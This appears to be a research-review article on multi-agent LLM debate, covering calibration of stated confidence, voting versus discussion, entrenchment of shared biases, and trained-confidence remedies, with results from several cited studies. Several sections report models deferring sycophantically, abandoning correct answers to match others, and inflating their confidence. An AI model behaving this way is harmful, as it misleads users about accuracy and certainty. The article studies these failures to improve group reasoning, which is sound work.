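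The result can be badly wrong if the models aren't calibrated. In the cross-model debates run by Prasad and Nguyen, QwQ-32B's closing reports averaged 92.8 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 64.0. These figures show how differently two models can report confidence, although they were estimates of winning a debate and don't show how confident either model would be on a quiz. Suppose two models always state these numbers when they answer a question, and each is right 70 percent of the time. The first model's answers then have a weight of 2.56 and the second's 0.575, so the first counts nearly four and a half times as much without being more accurate.

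If one model with the first habit answers yes and four with the second answer no, the log-odds for yes add up to 2.56 − 4 × 0.575, or 0.26, so the group assigns yes a probability of 56 percent. Each answer should have had a weight of 0.85, the log-odds of 70 percent. The group would then have assigned no a probability of 93 percent.

Averaging the probabilities is less sensitive to such habits. The average probability of yes in this example is 47 percent, so the four models' answer narrowly wins. Log-odds exaggerate differences near the top of the scale and are infinite at 100 percent, so a single score of 100 decides the answer. A developer would have to cap such scores, and models that always gave 100 would then all have the same weight.

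The answer in the example is wrong because the models inflate their confidence by different amounts. If every model always stated 92.8, all the weights would be equal and the method would reduce to a majority vote, but the group's confidence would be much too high. In a four-to-one split, it would give the majority's answer a probability of 99.95 percent instead of 93.

Equal inflation can also discard useful differences between models before their stated confidences become identical. A model that is right 80 percent of the time should outweigh three that are right 60 percent of the time, since its log-odds are 1.39 and theirs add up to 1.22. If all four models add 2 to their log-odds, the better model states about 97 percent and the others about 92 percent, and any two of the others now outweigh it.

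### Why discussion often adds little

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a simple vote with discussion on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. Each group had five copies of a small model, with no assigned sides. In one version of the discussion, a central agent combined the answers in each round. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
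|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of discussion | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of discussion | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Two rounds with a central agent | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Most of the benefit of using several models came from voting, and longer discussions lowered accuracy. On school mathematics, a larger Qwen model scored 94.3 percent with a vote and 94.0 percent after two rounds of discussion.

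Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of belief. Each agent has a bag of balls, with one colour for each possible answer, and draws a ball to decide what to answer. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer the group gave, including its own. If each of five agents starts with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, the group will give three right answers on average. On average, nine of the 15 balls in each bag will then be for the right answer, which is still 60 percent. In a single round the share could rise to 73 percent or fall to 40, but the gains and losses cancel out on average, so the probability of a correct answer has the martingale property.

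*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, by Xiaochen Zhu, Caiqi Zhang and colleagues, starts from this result. The result applies to similar agents that give every answer equal weight, and it assumes that they count answers without checking the reasons behind them. A model that could tell good reasons from bad ones would on average move towards the right answer. The proof therefore shows that counting answers isn't enough to improve accuracy, but it leaves open whether exchanging arguments can help. Still, Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat between rounds, as their theory predicts.

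Discussion can make a group less accurate even if its members remain as accurate as before. If five agents are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84 percent of the time. If discussion then makes them always agree, without changing how often each is right, the group's accuracy falls to 70 percent.

### Shared biases

Copies of a model don't make independent errors even before they deliberate. *When Debate Fails* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) argues that discussion reinforces the biases the copies share. A longer paper by the same researchers, *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), tests this with Fibonacci Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing objects from a pile, and neither may take more than twice what the other just took. The winning move can be calculated exactly, so the researchers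 could tell a correct consensus from a mistaken one.

They asked each model for a move 20 times to see which one it preferred, then let copies discuss the position for three rounds. If a model had chosen a move more than half the time before the discussion, it chose that move even more often afterwards, whether the move was right or wrong. The researchers describe the change with the formula

*p*(*t*+1) = *p*(*t*)² + 2*p*(*t*)(1 − *p*(*t*)) × *p*(0)

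where *p*(*t*) is the probability that an agent proposes the move after *t* rounds. Two agents either both propose it already, or disagree and settle on it with its original probability, *p*(0). A move that starts at 60 percent reaches about 74 percent after three rounds, while one that starts at 40 percent falls to about 26. The average gap between the formula and the data was only −2.5 percent, but positive and negative errors may have cancelled out in that average.

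This can be consistent with the flat accuracy Choi and colleagues found. If the right answer starts at 60 percent on one question and 40 percent on another, the formula predicts a gain on the first and an equal loss on the second. Average accuracy stays the same, but the group becomes more united on both questions, including the one it gets wrong. Unanimity after discussion is therefore weak evidence that copies of a model are right, even if none of them states how confident it is.

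To reduce this bias, Oh and colleagues had the models work out a general strategy before choosing a move and gave each agent a different prompt for the discussion. The strategy step raised average accuracy by 9.5 points over a standard prompt, but this comparison involved no discussion, so it shows the value of better preparation. The tests used mainly old models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and the strategy step didn't help Qwen3 4B, a small newer model.

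### Diverse answers and calibrated confidence

Zhu and colleagues tested two other remedies. The first was to start with more varied answers. They had a model produce ten answers and chose five that included as many different ones as possible. This raised the chance that at least one starting answer was right from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. But it also hides how popular each answer was. If the ten answers include five different ones, the selected group has one of each, so no answer has a majority.

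The second remedy is to have agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and give more weight to confident answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that this improves accuracy on average if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. An agent now adds more balls for a confident answer than for a doubtful one. If 60 percent of the answers are right, and agents state 8 when right and 6 when wrong, 67 percent of the balls they add are for right answers. If they always state 9, the share stays at 60 percent and there is no benefit. If they are more confident when wrong, discussion makes the group less accurate.

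Untrained models may not meet this condition. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that confidence after a second round of discussion had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness, but 0.69 with confidence in the first round. Agents mostly kept the confidence they had started with. Answers given with at least 90 percent confidence were right about 58 percent of the time, while those given with 60 to 70 percent confidence were right 62.9 percent of the time, so giving more weight to the confident answers would have been a mistake.

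Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the agents to state higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and to use the other agents' confidence when revising. They also trained a version without the confidence reward. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the six main question sets.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary discussion | 70.3 | 66.7 |
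| Diverse answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Diverse answers and trained confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Diverse answers, trained without confidence reward | 74.0 | 70.0 |

With both remedies, discussion became about 2 points more accurate than a vote. The last two rows give a better estimate of the confidence reward's contribution, 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The gains were less consistent than Zhu and colleagues suggest, because for both models, diverse answers alone did worse than a vote on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The agents also used only five of the ten answers sampled, so a vote over all ten would have been a fairer comparison for diverse answers.

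### When models agree too easily

Most deliberating models can change their answers, unlike debaters with assigned sides, so their confidence needn't follow the pattern of the 2025 experiment. They can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer because the other models disagree.

*Debate or Vote* gives an idea of how much accuracy groups could lose this way. In one version of the discussion, the researchers used the answer key to stop agents from changing a correct answer. For Qwen, this raised average accuracy after five rounds from about 71 to 83 percent. The 12-point gain is an upper limit on what a group could recover by keeping its correct answers, because the method also preserves lucky guesses and agents can guess again each round.

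Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, where five copies of Qwen were right 99 percent of the time when they voted without discussion and 67 percent of the time after three rounds of it. If the discussions began with answers similar to those votes, a correct majority became a wrong one on about a third of the questions. The models may have deferred too readily to each other, or several pages of calculations may have confused them.

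*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) links such errors more directly to sycophancy. The rate at which agents abandoned correct answers during disagreements correlated at 0.902 with their sycophancy scores. An agent that gives up a correct answer for a poor reason is likely to score high on both measures, so the correlation doesn't prove that sycophancy caused the errors. Groups of three agents resolved disagreements correctly more often than pairs, but a larger group doesn't always protect against bad advice. *The Cost of Consensus* cites work by Wynn and colleagues in which accuracy fell during discussion even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

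Vamosi and Forkert found that giving in can raise a model's confidence. A group could therefore end up unanimous and highly confident either because its members ignored criticism or because they accepted it too readily. It can be hard to tell which happened from the final confidence scores, so a developer has to record each agent's answer before and after it reads the others'.

### Groups with assigned roles

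The 2025 result applies most directly to groups that include a permanent advocate or critic. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), for instance, one model judges an answer and others criticize it, for up to three rounds. If a developer asks a critic how likely its objection is to be correct, the number may be too high for the same reasons a debater's is, and it may rise between rounds. A critic that speaks only once can't show escalation, but it may still be overconfident.

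Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied a group of this kind in *The Confident Liar*. One copy of GPT-4o mini argued that an essay deserved a score within a certain range, and another looked for weaknesses in that argument. The design also includes a third agent, with no side, that reads both and gives the score. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each word, or piece of a word, as it wrote, rather than asking the agents how confident they were. GPT-5 mini then graded how well each agent followed its instructions, justified its claims and used evidence from the essay.

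These probabilities correlated with the quality of the reasoning more strongly for the advocate (0.335 on average) than for the critic (0.177). Given one response with a serious failure and one without, someone using the probabilities to pick the flawed one would be right 80 percent of the time for the advocate and 63 percent for the critic. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest relation for each measure of quality.

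Keramati and colleagues also plan to test whether the probabilities predict the accuracy of the final answer, but their reported results cover only the quality of the reasoning. Those results may not carry over to accuracy, since a model can assign high probability to every word of a familiar falsehood. The weaker relation for critics is a problem for anyone hoping to replace critics' stated confidence with these probabilities. It doesn't show that critics are overconfident, because a word's probability measures how predictable the word was, not how likely the critic thinks it is to be right.

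### Comparing the remedies

A developer can correct inflated confidence by recording how often each model is right when it states a given number, then using that rate in place of the number. In the log-odds example, this would turn both 92.8 and 64.0 into 70 and make the weights equal. The method requires questions with known answers. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) measured each model's accuracy and stated confidence on 100 logic games before the teams were formed, which would provide the data for games of that kind.

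A developer can use such a record to correct the average level of a model's confidence, but not to make the model better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model's stated confidence is always 100, the developer can replace it with the model's overall accuracy, which is still useful for comparing it with other models. The record must also come from the same stage of the discussion as the answers being corrected. If confidence rises between rounds while accuracy stays flat, a correction based on first answers will leave later confidence too high. The best evidence for correcting confidence is the gain of 1 or 2 points that Zhu and colleagues achieved through training. They describe limited improvements from earlier methods, which corrected the numbers afterwards.

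If two copies of a model argue opposite sides, comparing their reported confidence can partly cancel their inflation without any record. Suppose they report 90 and 70 percent, and having a side adds the same amount to the log-odds of each. Subtracting one copy's log-odds from the other's removes that amount. Half the difference is 0.675, which gives the first copy a corrected chance of 66 percent and the second 34 percent. The method fails when the two models inflate by different amounts. If QwQ-32B and Gemini each reported their average closing confidence, it would give QwQ-32B a 73 percent chance even if the sides were equally strong. It also can't help a group that has a critic but no opposing advocate.

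Hiding confidence scores from the other agents is simpler. It is meant to prevent what *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* calls "overconfidence cascades", in which visible scores speed up agreement on a mistaken answer. Hiding the scores doesn't correct them, though. In the 2025 self-debates, confidence rose by about 11 points whether or not the opponent could see it. Hiding scores also discards useful information if they are well calibrated, which is why Zhu and colleagues had their agents share them. It therefore makes most sense when a developer has no evidence that confident answers are more accurate. Even then, an agent can express its confidence in the wording of its argument. Voting before any discussion avoids that influence too, and the results in *Debate or Vote* support it for groups of small models.

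An agent with no side can make the final estimate without the bias that comes from defending one, but it may still agree too readily or share the others' mistakes. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, judges with higher sycophancy scores tended to fail more often to resolve disagreements correctly (a correlation of 0.639), partly because they copied the debaters' answers. The central agents in *Debate or Vote* also did worse on average than a vote. For Qwen, however, nearly all of that difference came from arithmetic and school mathematics, and on the other five question sets the two methods averaged within a point of each other.

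Those central agents don't fairly test this remedy for assigned-side overconfidence, because none of the agents they heard from had a side to defend. A better test would have an agent with no side read the arguments of an advocate and a critic and estimate the probability of each answer. The experimenter could then compare that agent's accuracy and calibration with those of the two debaters, and with those of a vote among copies that answered before anyone received a role.
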